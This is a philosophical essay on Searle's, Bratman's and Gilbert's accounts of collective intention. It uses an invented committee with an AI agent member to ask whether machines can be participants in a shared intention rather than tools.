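# Individualist theories of collective intentionality and whether AI systems can take part

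## What is it for people to intend something together?

Collective intentionality is the capacity of several agents to intend, believe or accept something together. Two friends carrying a sofa upstairs exercise it, and so do the players in a string quartet. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in a 1990 paper, "Collective Intentions and Actions", but the idea is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) finds it in Aristotle's notion of common striving and in Rousseau's collective will. Philosophers and social scientists study it partly because much of social life seems to depend on it. For example, a banknote differs from a blank slip of paper at least in part because people together treat it as money.

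Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert each give an account of what it takes for people to intend something together, and none of these accounts relies on a conscious group mind over and above the people involved. They were writing mainly about human beings. Whether an AI system could be one of the agents who intend together, or only a tool they use, depends on what each account requires.

In philosophy, intentionality is the capacity of mental states to be about something. A belief that the shop is shut is about the shop, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. Intentions are one kind of mental state with this capacity, and unlike wishes, they settle what to do. Someone who has wondered for weeks whether to spend August in Lisbon stops wondering once she intends to go, and starts looking for flights and a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes how a person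 forms an intention by deciding among options, and how the intention then leads her to plan the means.

### Running for shelter, and dancing

Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007) starts from an example of Searle's. People are sitting in different parts of a park when it begins to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to reach the shelter, independently of what the others intend or do. Now suppose the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them all converge on the shelter. Their bodies may move in exactly the same way as before, but only the dancers are doing something together.

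Ludwig reasons that since everything else is constant, the difference must lie in what the individuals intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes. This inference is strong but not conclusive. Some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe explain intention in terms of intentional action, and they would not begin by looking for a difference inside people's heads. People may also do some things jointly without anyone intending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of severe environmental damage that many people cause as a side effect of their separate projects, though it is debatable whether the polluters act jointly in any interesting sense. Either way, Searle, Bratman and Gilbert focus on cases where people mean to do what they do together.

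Coordination alone does not distinguish the dancers from the runners, because runners heading for one small shelter also take care not to knock each other over. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) compares two pairs of people washing dishes. Ayesha and Ahmed wash up together. Two unsociable people wash up side by side in a cramped communal kitchen, each anticipating the other's movements and politely working around them. The second pair may need to coordinate very tightly, but they are not engaged in a joint activity.

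The runners would still be running separately even if it were common knowledge among them that everyone is making for the shelter. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. (Miller, in *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's essays, explains it for two people in terms of true beliefs, about the fact and then about each other's beliefs.) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports a similar case from Bratman. You and I each intend to paint the same house, and this is common knowledge between us. That does not ensure that we will paint it together, since we might each turn up with a brush and avoid the other by luck.

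The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example similar to one that Gilbert has used. A company sets up one committee to draft a dress code and another to assess the new phone system, and by coincidence the two have exactly the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge within each committee. It still seems possible for the dress code committee to hold that opinion while the phone committee has no opinion on the matter. If so, a group's belief is not just a belief that its members commonly know they have, because the two committees have the same members with the same beliefs, yet only one committee holds the opinion. The encyclopedia notes that Angelo Corlett has disputed examples of this sort, but that most theorists side with Gilbert. The committee example concerns only belief, but the house painters example shows that the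 same problem arises for intentions.

A theory of collective intentionality therefore has to identify what is present in the ballet and missing in the rain, without presupposing the notion of acting together that it is supposed to explain. It should also explain how an intention about what *we* do leads individual people to act, since each dancer still has to do their own running. And it should specify who shares the intention.

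A participant is an agent whose own attitudes or commitments help to make up a collective intention, as opposed to a tool or an outside influence. The rain, for example, influenced everyone in the park but was not a participant. Someone can also belong to an organization and do work that advances its goal without sharing the intention to reach it, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The United States raises its spending on physics to win the space race against the Soviet Union. A graduate student takes the money, does research on rockets and satellites, and teaches undergraduates. He would not have entered the field without the funding, but he does not care about the space race; he wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage. His work advances the country's aim, but he is not committed to that aim in the way that a dancer is committed to the ballet.

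### Two claims that pull against each other

Most of the debate concerns two claims that nearly everyone in it accepts in some form. The Irreducibility Claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels it, is that collective intentionality is not just a sum or pattern of individual intentionality. The Individual Ownership Claim is that the participating individuals have the collective intentionality, and that all of an individual's intentionality is his or her own.

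Ordinary language supports irreducibility, as do the examples of the house painters and the runners. Ludwig points out that "We sang the national anthem" has two readings. On the distributive reading, each of us sang it, possibly in different towns. On the collective reading, we sang it together, which implies that each of us sang it but does not follow from that. "We intend to sing the national anthem" is ambiguous in the same way, and the collective reading is the one that needs explaining.

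The claim that collective intentions do not reduce to individual ones can be weak or strong, depending on what counts as a reduction. Most writers accept the weak claim that a set of ordinary individual intentions does not amount to a collective intention, even when everybody knows about them. Searle makes the stronger claim that no set of intentions of the form "I intend" is enough, whatever beliefs about other people are added. Bratman accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one.

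Individual ownership is just as hard to give up. If we intend to visit the Taj Mahal together, the intention belongs to you and me, not to some third party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several reasons for this claim. The naturalistic reason is that intentional states are features of brains, and cooperating people do not merge their brains. Another is that what a person thinks depends only on what goes on in that person's mind. A third is that it seems only my own intentions can commit me to a course of action, and yours can at most give me something to take into account.

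One could escape the tension by saying that the group itself intends. Grammar gives this some support. In "I intend to sing", "I" refers to the one who intends, so perhaps "we" in "We intend to sing" refers to a further agent, the group. Ludwig calls this a powerful argument but wants to resist it. Like Searle, he believes that a mental state must either be conscious or be a disposition to produce, among other things, conscious states, and he sees no reason to think that groups have a consciousness of their own. The graduate student suggests a different objection. Even if the United States did have a mind, that would not explain what it is for an individual to be committed to a joint undertaking, because someone can be part of the larger agent and not care about its aims.

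Émile Durkheim explained social facts by a collective consciousness, which, on a common but contested reading, takes control of individuals and bypasses their own psychology. Max Weber started from individuals who act on their expectations of one another, but he could not treat people as fully rational when they simply rely on each other to do their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as the two hazards that later theories have to avoid.

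Wilfrid Sellars, whose work on "we-intentions" is the starting point for many later writers, noticed a further difficulty. I can intend only what I take to be up to me, at least to some degree. If I own an intention about what you and I will do, I seem to intend your conduct as well as mine, and your conduct is up to you. So ownership raises a problem even for someone with no interest in group minds.

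### Where to put the "we"

On the usual analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an intention has a content (what it is about), a mode (the kind of attitude it is) and a subject (the one whose intention it is). Intending to go to Agra, for example, differs in mode from fearing to go there. Searle, Bratman and Gilbert disagree about which of these parts makes an intention collective.

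Searle, Bratman and Gilbert differ on what makes an intention shared. Searle locates it in the mode of the attitude. Each participant has in their own mind a we-intention, which has the form "we intend" and which no combination of "I intend" and beliefs can replace. Bratman locates it in the content, so that a shared intention consists of personal intentions, each an intention *that we* do something, which interlock in the right way under common knowledge. Gilbert locates it in the subject, because people who share an intention are jointly committed to intend something as a body, and none of them can cancel that commitment alone.

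An individualist theory, as the term is used here, holds that collective intentions exist only in, or through, the minds of individual participants, with no separate group mind. Searle's and Bratman's theories clearly qualify, but philosophers disagree about Gilbert's. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, recommends setting aside what she calls the singularist assumption, that in the human domain only single human beings have intentions. Understanding Society's *Gilbert on social facts* (2019) presents her as an opponent of Weber's individualism, but Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, takes her "plural subject" to be nothing more than several people who are jointly committed. If Smith is right, Gilbert is an individualist in the broad sense used here, though not in the narrower sense that she attacks.

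The accounts may not compete at all. Butterfill argues that people could deliberately think and act as if one theory of shared intention or another were true of them, and that no single theory would then cover all the cases. This assumes that living by a theory can help to make it true, and he grants that people's success in following one may be quite limited. His objection to how philosophers introduce the topic is harder to dismiss. They use examples such as walking together or painting a house together, which fit more than one theory. An AI system might therefore qualify on one account and fail on another, and neither result would tell us which account is correct.

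### The purchasing committee

An invented case will make the tests concrete. A company lets a committee choose its suppliers. The members are two managers, Ana and Ben, and an AI agent, a software system that carries out multi-step tasks and can act in other computer systems without a person approving each step. Each member has one vote. The agent also draws up the shortlist before the vote and sends the orders afterwards.

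Suppose all three votes go to the same supplier. The minutes will look the same whether Ana and Ben chose together or each voted without considering the other, just as the running looked the same in the park and in the ballet. The minutes also don't show whether the agent is a third participant in what the committee intends, or whether Ana and Ben intend the purchase together and use the agent as they would use a spreadsheet.

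The agent's vote does not settle the matter either. The company could have ruled that a coin toss counts as the third vote. The toss would then decide every split between Ana and Ben, but nobody would think that the coin intended to buy anything. The company's rules confer a vote, whereas being a participant depends on having the right sort of attitudes or commitments. So one question is whether the agent is a participant, and Searle, Bratman and Gilbert give different tests for this.

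A separate question is who holds the power. "Power to" is the ability to bring something about, and "power over" is the ability to affect what another agent does or can do. Sending an order exercises "power to" because it brings about a purchase. Leaving a supplier off the shortlist exercises "power over" Ana and Ben because it affects what they can choose, whether or not they ever learn that the supplier made an offer. They can outvote the agent on any supplier that reaches the committee, but nobody votes on the shortlist. Neither definition mentions collective intention, and the three accounts are not theories of power. Inferring the agent's power from its standing as a participant, or the reverse, therefore requires a further premise.

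## What is Searle's we-intention, and could an AI system have one?

On Searle's account, a we-intention exists in one participant's mind, so an AI system could have one only if it had the right kind of mind. Searle had argued in 1980, before his 1990 paper on collective intentions, that running a program does not give a machine a mind. Someone could accept either that argument or his account of we-intentions without accepting the other.

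### The graduates and their pact

Searle's main target in 1990 was an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, which he considered the best of its type. Their analysis uses only ordinary attitudes that a single person holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a member of a group has the relevant intention toward some activity if she intends to do her part in it, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this.

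Searle's counterexample to this is a graduating class at a business school. The students have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, and they conclude that the best way to help humanity is to pursue their own selfish interests. Each intends to do that and knows that the others do too. So each intends to do his part in helping humanity and has the beliefs that Tuomela and Miller require. But the graduates aren't acting together when they go their separate ways and try to get rich.

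In Searle's second version of the story, the graduates all meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity together, each by pursuing his own selfish interests (discussed in Tieffenbach 2013, *Invisible-hand explanations*). Now they do have a collective intention, although their careers may go exactly as before.

Tuomela and Miller could reply that the graduates without a pact don't really intend to do their *part*, because a part always belongs to something people do together. Searle answers that this reply assumes the notion the analysis was supposed to explain. If "part" means only a contribution to some result, these graduates satisfy the analysis. If it means a contribution to a joint action, the analysis is circular.

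Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, objects that one counterexample can't refute a whole approach, and notes that Searle admitted he had not ruled out a successful reductive analysis. I think the dilemma about "part" is a stronger objection than the counterexample alone, because it threatens any analysis that relies on that word, though not those that do without it.

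The pact also changes more than the graduates' intentions, because in making it they exchange promises. Someone could accept everything Searle says about the two classes and still think that the promises make the difference, rather than a special kind of intention. The example is good evidence that a common goal and common knowledge are not enough, but weaker evidence about what else is needed.

Tieffenbach gives a more everyday example of the same gap. Drivers keep to the right because each expects the others to, and each wants the pattern to hold. On her reading, they produce the pattern deliberately but individually, without a we-intention. She acknowledges that sceptics could cite passages in which the theorists of such conventions describe something closer to a meeting of minds.

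### One intention, two levels

Searle works out what a person with a we-intention intends by using the example of two cooks, Jones and Smith, who are making a hollandaise sauce. Jones stirs while Smith slowly pours in the ingredients.

Searle starts from his theory of individual intention, on which an intention refers to itself. Suppose John intends to fire a gun by pulling the trigger. He carries out this intention only if the intention itself causes the trigger to move and the trigger makes the gun fire. If he instead pulls the trigger by accident while reaching into a drawer for a pair of scissors, as in Ludwig's example, the gun fires but he hasn't carried out his intention.

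Searle considers four ways of extending this to Jones:

- Jones has only an individual intention, that his stirring should mix the sauce. This leaves out the cooperation. Jones might simply have noticed Smith pouring and taken the opportunity to stir.
- Jones has only a collective intention, that the sauce should get mixed. This leaves out his own contribution, and Searle finds it mysterious how such an intention could move Jones's arm.
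- Jones has a collective intention that causes him to have an individual intention to stir. But when Jones intends that they make the sauce, he intends to bring about a sauce. He doesn't intend to bring about another intention in himself.
- Jones has one complex intention, in which the goal is collective and the means is individual.

Searle prefers the last of these. He writes its form roughly as follows, where A is the stirring and B is the mixing of the sauce:

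> collective B by means of singular A (this intention causes A, which causes B)

In ordinary English, Jones intends that *we make the sauce by way of my stirring*. Stirring is a means of making the sauce, just as pulling a trigger is a means of firing a gun, so Jones has a single intention with a means and an end. Smith's intention has the same end (B) but a different means (A), his pouring. On the purchasing committee, Ana's we-intention would be that *we choose a supplier by way of my voting*.

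Searle was not sure this analysis was right, and claimed only that it was better than the other three. Ludwig doubts that it excludes the opportunists. Each cook might think he is merely taking advantage of what the other is doing, yet still aim, by means of his own action, at a result that the two of them will produce. That looks like a collective B by means of a singular A, although the cooks are not intentionally making the sauce together.

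Searle could answer that "collective" means more than "produced by both of us". But then it seems to mean "done together", the notion that made Tuomela and Miller's account circular. Searle avoids this circularity only because he takes the collective element as basic and doesn't try to reduce it. His notation shows where that element goes in an intention, but not what it is.

### A we-intention in a vat

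Searle's account is shaped by two constraints, which Ludwig quotes from the 1990 paper and accepts. The first is that society consists only of individuals, which rules out a group mind. The second is that an individual could have the same thoughts and intentions even if he were completely mistaken about what is happening around him.

Searle applies the second constraint even to extreme cases. He writes that he could have all the intentions he has now, including his we-intentions, even if he were a brain in a vat, that is, a brain kept alive in a laboratory and fed artificial experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example. I see you leaning against your stalled car and start pushing it, with an intention I would express as "we are pushing the car". In fact you are only stretching your calves before a run. My intention is the same as if you had been pushing,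 and it would be the same even if I were hallucinating and nobody was there.

Searle (1995) argues in *The Construction of Social Reality* that an intention about *us* can exist in one person's head. He thinks this can seem odd because of a fallacy, the inference that because all my mental life is inside my brain, all of it must take a form that refers only to me. Philosophers who missed this mistake, he argues, thought they had to choose between reducing "we intend" to "I intend" and believing in a collective mind separate from individual minds.

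His examples in the book clarify how individual intentions derive from collective ones. A violinist in an orchestra plays her part as part of *our* performing the symphony, and her intention to play these notes derives from that collective intention. If a violinist practising alone finds that someone in the next room happens to be playing the same piece in time with her, the sound may be just as well synchronized, but neither player's intention derives from a collective one. Even two prizefighters have a we-intention, because they have to cooperate in having a fight before either can try to win it.

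The brain-in-a-vat constraint is the more controversial one. According to externalist theories of content, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Deborah Tollefsen bases an objection on this view, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If a brain that has never had contact with water can't have intentions about water, then a brain that has never dealt with other agents may be unable to have intentions about "us". Donald Davidson held that nobody could have the concept of another agent without taking part in a social practice of interpretation. Searle can reply that externalism is disputed, but as Tollefsen notes, his account then depends on a controversial position in the philosophy of mind. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* argues that his internalism is much more radical than that of other internalists, and that it defeats itself when he applies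 it to social facts.

### Is a solitary we-intention worth having?

If I can have a we-intention when nobody else is there, then having one is not the same as sharing one. Ludwig illustrates this with Jules, Jim and Jill, inmates of three widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. By coincidence, each dreams that an angel assigns him or her a role in a plot to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners who must remain unknown. They escape, plant explosives at three different points on the bridge, and happen to set them off at about the same time, destroying it. All three had we-intentions with matching contents and did what they intended to do, but they did not blow up the bridge together intentionally.

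So Searle needs further conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he doesn't say what they are. It suggests that he would presumably want everyone's "we" to refer to the same people. That wouldn't be enough, because you and I could still have incompatible plans for what we will do this afternoon, or agree on the plan but give no weight to each other's intentions.

Searle can naturally reply that he was describing what goes on in each participant, not what it takes for several to share an intention. He can add that the partners must exist, that their we-intentions must match and that they must know about one another. These conditions don't violate the brain-in-a-vat constraint, which applies to the individual's intention and not to the joint action. I find this reply adequate as a defence, but Searle concedes a good deal by making it. He introduced we-intentions to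 explain the difference between the dancers and the people running from the rain, and now they explain only part of it.

Margaret Gilbert and Anthonie Meijers object instead that we-intentions impose no obligations on anyone. If a football player doesn't do his part in a pass play, his teammates are entitled to rebuke him. It is hard to see how a state that I could have while hallucinating would give anyone that right. Searle could reply that the obligations come from something else, such as an agreement to play, since he holds that whoever makes a promise places himself under an obligation. But then people could have a collective intention without being obligated to one another, which Gilbert would not accept.

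Another worry is that calling we-intentions primitive explains little. Ludwig asks us to imagine that you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help. You now believe that you are pushing it with him, and you intend to go on doing so. Ludwig asks whether your intention has really changed into a different kind of mental state. He also observes that we normally have different verbs for different kinds of attitude, such as "hope" and "fear", but use "intend" with both "I" and "we". Deliberating about whether to join others also seems much like deliberating about anything else. Zaibert argues, more harshly, that Searle's formula for the sauce is the formula for firing a gun with the word "collective" attached to one of its variables. He says it describes a complex individual intention, and an intention can be complex without being collective. Miller (not the Miller who worked with Tuomela)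 holds in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* that we-intentions of this special kind are neither desirable nor necessary, because collective ends can serve the same purpose.

Ludwig does not regard his own objections as decisive. Any theory has to take something as basic, and Searle can say that he stopped where he did after seeing reductions fail. Searle also gives a biological reason for stopping there, pointing out that many species cooperate and describing the capacity for collective intentionality as biologically primitive. He uses the example of hyenas moving in a pack to kill a lion to argue that the capacity doesn't depend on the elaborate beliefs about beliefs that reductive accounts ascribe to people. Zaibert replies that hyenas want the lion dead but probably can't intend anything, because an intention in Searle's sense has to represent itself as the cause of the action.

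Because Searle treats the we-intention as primitive, he doesn't identify anything it does that an observer could look for in a machine. His claims about machines come almost entirely from his general theory of mind.

### The argument against AI participants

That theory distinguishes two ways of being about something. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle describes a football coach who draws a play, using circles to stand for the quarterback and the linemen. The circles represent players only because people have given them that job, so their intentionality is derived, like that of written words. The coach's own thoughts about the quarterback have original intentionality, since they are about him without anyone else having to interpret them.

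Suppose the committee's AI agent produces the sentence "We intend to sign with the cheaper supplier". Ana and Ben understand it, and it is about a supplier. But so is the same sentence in last month's minutes, and nobody thinks that the paper intends anything. Searle's work of 1980 and 1990 can be combined into an argument that the agent is no different:

1. A we-intention is a mental state with original intentionality.
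2. Running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce original intentionality.
3. The agent has nothing besides its program that would produce it.
4. So the agent has no we-intention.

The Chinese room, a thought experiment from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), supports the second premise. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running the program can't be what produces understanding.

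Searle's argument targets what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He does not object to weak AI, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers simulate thought and are useful for studying it, as they are for studying the weather. The argument also applies to today's AI agents, even though they rely on neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, whereas programmers in 1980 wrote their rules by hand. Searle intended it to cover any simulation of mental phenomena by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. The man in the room could also do a neural network's arithmetic, given enough paper and a very long time.

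### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle replies by imagining that the man memorizes the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man has become host to a second system whose understanding he doesn't share. This sounds bizarre, but Searle infers that the system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't, and he hasn't established the principle that this inference requires. He can't rely on the principle that a whole never understands unless some part of it does, because he believes that brains understand and individual neurons don't. At most, though, the systems reply shows that the man's lack of understanding doesn't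 settle the question, and it gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand.

Proponents of the robot reply concede that a program sealed in a room understands nothing, and propose putting the computer in a robot, whose cameras and limbs would causally connect its symbols to the things they stand for. The purchasing agent already has modest connections of this kind, since it reads real price lists and its orders bring pallets to the warehouse. Searle responds that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he didn't understand. He adds that proponents of the reply have tacitly given up on strong AI, since they appeal to something beyond the program.

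That last point is correct, but it helps the argument against the agent less than it may seem to. If causal contact with the world can supply original intentionality, the second premise still holds but the third is false, because the agent would have something besides its program. Externalists about content have good reason to take this possibility seriously, although contact with the world might be necessary for intentionality without being sufficient. Searle can't, because of his own constraint on we-intentions. If a brain in a vat could have every intention that he has, contact with the world isn't what gives those intentions their content. So the assumption that allows Ana to have a we-intention without a partner also rules out the most promising way for the agent to acquire one.

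### If intentions are what they do

Functionalism defines each kind of mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, a state that settles what to do and prompts a search for means might be an intention whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon, and if running a program can give a system states with the right roles, the second premise is false.

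Searle also offers the Chinese room as a counterexample to functionalism, because the room gives all the right answers and nobody in it understands them. Functionalists reply that giving the right answers is only part of the functional role. The internal organization matters too, and once we imagine it in full detail, we should be less confident of our intuition that nothing understands. Neither side has a conclusive argument. I think the room shows that good conversation doesn't prove understanding, but it doesn't rule out that some organization of a computer's states could be enough.

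But functionalism alone doesn't make the agent a participant. On a functionalist view, a we-intention is whatever plays the we-intention role, and we still have to specify that role. Searle's account helps little here because, as Zaibert points out, its formula for making the sauce together differs from its formula for firing the gun by only one label.

One could also reject the first premise. Daniel Dennett denied that original and derived intentionality differ in any deep way, because he thought natural selection gave human thoughts their content in much the way that designers give content to a machine's states. If he is right, the agent's states can't be disqualified just because their meaning comes from elsewhere. But one can't plausibly keep the distinction and say that derived intentionality is enough for being a participant, because then the minutes would be a participant too.

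### How much of this depends on biology?

Searle's claim that collective intentionality is biologically primitive is about where the capacity comes from and whether it reduces to anything else. It doesn't imply that artefacts can't have the capacity, although his vocabulary suggests that it does. Pumping blood is a biological function, yet there are artificial hearts, as Searle mentions in another context.

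The second premise is about programs and doesn't mention biology, so it would apply equally to a program run on living cells. Searle infers that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. A machine with those powers need not be made of flesh, and *Minds, brains, and programs* explicitly allows that it could think.

The third premise depends on a claim about biology. To show that the agent has *nothing* that would produce original intentionality, we have to say what does produce it, and Searle says that brains do. Lepore (1998), in *Speech acts and intentionality*, points out that Searle treats collective intentions like other mental phenomena, as states that the brain both causes and realizes. But nobody knows which of the brain's causal powers produce original intentionality, so we can't rule out that some computer has them, although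 we have no particular reason to think that an office server does. Even if a program is never enough to produce a mind, it doesn't follow that nothing that runs a program has one. Searle agrees, since he thinks that we can describe human beings as running programs too.

His later work makes the third premise even harder to assess. In *The Construction of Social Reality* he describes computation as relative to observers, meaning that a physical process counts as computation only because someone interprets it that way. This strengthens the second premise, because something that depends on an interpreter can hardly be the source of original intentionality. But if we are only interpreting a machine when we say it runs a program, we have said very little about the machine itself, and the question becomes one about its hardware.

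Searle holds that mental states must be at least potentially conscious. Anyone who accepts this has a further reason to exclude the agent, provided it isn't conscious. Consciousness is probably the main point of disagreement. A functionalist who rejects the Chinese room argument and a follower of Searle who accepts it could agree about everything the agent does and still disagree about whether any of it could be conscious.

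### Ana's half of the partnership

Even if the argument succeeds and the agent intends nothing, Ana may intend more than to use a tool. She may intend that "we", meaning she and the agent, find a good supplier by way of her voting. On Searle's account this is a we-intention, like the one I have when I think I am helping someone push their car but they are only stretching. Ana is mistaken about her situation because the agent has no mind, but she is still sincere and her intention is the same.

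Ana's thoughts and feelings can't give the agent a we-intention, because each participant has to have their own. At most, her attitudes can help give the agent a status, such as voting member, since in Searle's theory people create statuses by collectively recognizing them.

If Ana is herself convinced by the Chinese room, it is unclear whether she can we-intend with the agent. The brain-in-a-vat constraint allows for error and illusion, but it doesn't obviously allow someone to intend that *we* push the car when she knows she is alone. Ana might therefore be able to we-intend with the agent only as long as she is wrong about it. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that a we-intention presupposes a "Background" sense of others as candidates for cooperation, and the Background consists of abilities and dispositions, not beliefs. So Ana might sincerely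 deny in a seminar that the agent has a mind, then go back to her desk and work with it in the "we" form out of habit. Whether people actually do this is an empirical question that Searle's theory leaves open.

People sometimes report feeling that they are working *with* a machine, as a partner. If Ana says that she and the agent are choosing a supplier together, she may be describing her own intention accurately, and her colleagues have no better source for it. But her report isn't evidence that the agent intends anything. We could learn a good deal from a thousand such reports about which machines people tend to treat as partners, but we would expect the same reports if none of the machines intended anything. The feeling is also weaker evidence that Ana has a we-intention than it appears. She might have a sense of company while she works and still intend only that *I* get the shortlist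 done, with some help. To find out, one would have to ask whether she votes as part of something she takes herself and the agent to be doing, or whether she would describe her aim in the same way if the agent were a spreadsheet.

A one-sided we-intention can also keep the humans from sharing an intention with each other. Suppose Ana's "we" covers herself, Ben and the agent, while Ben's covers only himself and Ana. Each intends that we choose a supplier, and they vote the same way. But if sharing an intention requires that everyone's "we" refer to the same group, then Ana and Ben don't share one, even though both are capable of it. Searle could avoid this by saying that Ana also has a narrower we-intention that covers only herself and Ben, or that "we" refers to whoever is actually cooperating, whatever Ana believes about the agent. The second option is hard to reconcile with his view that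 what she intends doesn't depend on whether her beliefs are true.

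## What is Bratman's shared intention?

Bratman builds shared intention out of the ordinary intentions with which people organize their own lives. He changes what these intentions are about and how one person's intention connects with another's, rather than putting the "we" into a special kind of attitude, as Searle did. His account therefore starts with someone planning alone.

### A trip to Boston

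Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of a traveller who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month. She can decide later how to get from the airport to her sister's house. But her plan already gives her a problem to solve, which is how to get a plane ticket, and it rules out some options, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead. The plan also persists, so unless she learns something new, she doesn't reconsider each morning whether to go.

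Each of these roles comes with a norm of rationality. Means-end coherence requires her to settle on the necessary means in good time. Consistency requires her intentions to fit with her beliefs and with one another, so that she could carry them all out as one larger plan. Stability requires some resistance to reconsidering what she has decided. A planning agent is one whose intentions play these roles and who accepts the norms, at least implicitly.

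Desires and beliefs don't work like this. The traveller can rationally want to be in Boston and in Paris on the same day, but she can't rationally intend both. Also, believing that you will do something doesn't leave you with the problem of how to do it. As Bratman (2008) observes in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, a socially awkward man may believe that he will offend someone at a party, but he doesn't look for a way to do it.

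According to Bratman, shared intentions coordinate what people do and plan in pursuit of a joint activity, and give them a framework for bargaining and deliberating about how to go about it. If ordinary intentions, suitably connected, would do this just by working as intentions normally do, there is no need to posit anything further. He limits the claim to "modest sociality", his term for joint activity in small groups where nobody has authority over the others. This includes a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, and institutions need a further theory.

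A shared intention in this sense is a whole structure of connected attitudes held by different people, so it can't exist in one person's head. A brain in a vat might intend that "we" paint a house, but the other person's attitudes would be missing. The structure also doesn't amount to a group mind. Bratman follows Donald Davidson in thinking that anything with one intention must have many other attitudes that cohere with it, and two people who walk together rarely share enough attitudes for that.

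### Sue and Jake paint a house

Bratman gives his fullest list of conditions in his book *Shared Agency* (2014). Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a paper from a symposium on the book, sets them out. In slightly simplified form, with J standing for any joint activity, they are:

1. Each participant intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J by way of both participants' intentions that they J, and by way of responding to each other, with subplans that mesh.
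3. Each believes that if both intentions persist, they will J because of those intentions, and that each intention depends on the other for its persistence.
4. The intentions do depend on each other in this way.
5. All of this is common knowledge between them.
6. The shared intention leads to their J-ing through each one's responsiveness to the other.

Bratman proposes that the conditions up to and including common knowledge are enough for a shared intention, and that the participants' responsiveness to one another in carrying it out makes the result a shared intentional activity.

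Sue and Jake, from one of Ludwig's examples, are going to paint a house. Suppose Sue intends only to paint the front and expects Jake to paint the back. She does not intend *that they paint the house*, so if Jake's ladder breaks, nothing in her plans gives her a reason to lend him hers. If she does intend that they paint the house, his painting is part of her goal, and means-end coherence puts rational pressure on her to help. Bratman illustrates the difference between expecting someone's contribution and intending it with a stranger on Fifth Avenue who walks beside you, knows you will keep walking, and would thwart you if he could.

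Jake and Sue might each intend that they paint the house and still not share the intention. Suppose Jake plans to do it by twisting Sue's arm and dragging the brush in her hand along the wall. This is a version of Bratman's Mafia case. In Bratman (2014), the slides of a lecture, one person intends that "we" go to San Francisco by throwing the other into the trunk of his car. The requirement that the intentions interlock excludes such cases from shared intention, because each person must intend the activity to come about partly through the *other's* intention.

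The Mafia case doesn't rule out every kind of coercion. Jake might threaten Sue until she forms the intention that they paint the house, and then rely on that intention. Bratman finds it plausible that some people act together even though one coerced the other into taking part. Interlocking rules out bypassing someone's intention, but not pressuring them into forming it. People can therefore share an intention without having joined freely or on equal terms.

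Subplans are the more detailed plans each person forms for carrying out the intention. They mesh if it is possible to carry them all out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over. These plans don't mesh, but that alone doesn't prevent a shared intention. Sue and Jake need only intend that their plans *will* mesh, which gives them a reason to discuss the colour. The condition fails if Jake intends to swap the labels on the tins so that Sue applies his green while thinking it is her purple. He would be relying on her intention to paint the house but overriding her plan for how to do it.

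Two people can share an intention to paint together even if their reasons differ. Bratman imagines that one painter can't stand the old colour and the other can't stand the mildew. Similarly, Ana and Ben could share an intention to choose a supplier even if Ana wants a cheap one and Ben wants one who delivers on time. But they couldn't share that intention if each planned to get a choice made by deceiving the other.

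The belief condition fails if Sue is convinced that Jake will never get out of bed, even if he sincerely intends to paint. She may hope that they paint the house, but she has no basis for planning on it.

The intentions must also depend on each other to persist. This condition fails if Jake would still intend that they paint the house after Sue had dropped the idea. Bratman lists three possible grounds for this dependence. The activity may be worth doing only together, as for Romeo and Juliet, or feasible only together, as for two people moving a piano, or the participants may have exchanged assurances that oblige each to continue while the other does. Any of these is enough, so Bratman doesn't treat promises or obligations as essential to shared intention, which is his main disagreement with Gilbert.

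Now suppose that Sue and Jake have each found out about the other's intention from the other's shopping list, but neither knows that the other knows. Their intentions aren't common knowledge, so they can't agree how to divide up the walls. Bratman argues that planning together is part of what a shared intention is for, and people can hardly plan how to carry out an intention they don't know they share.

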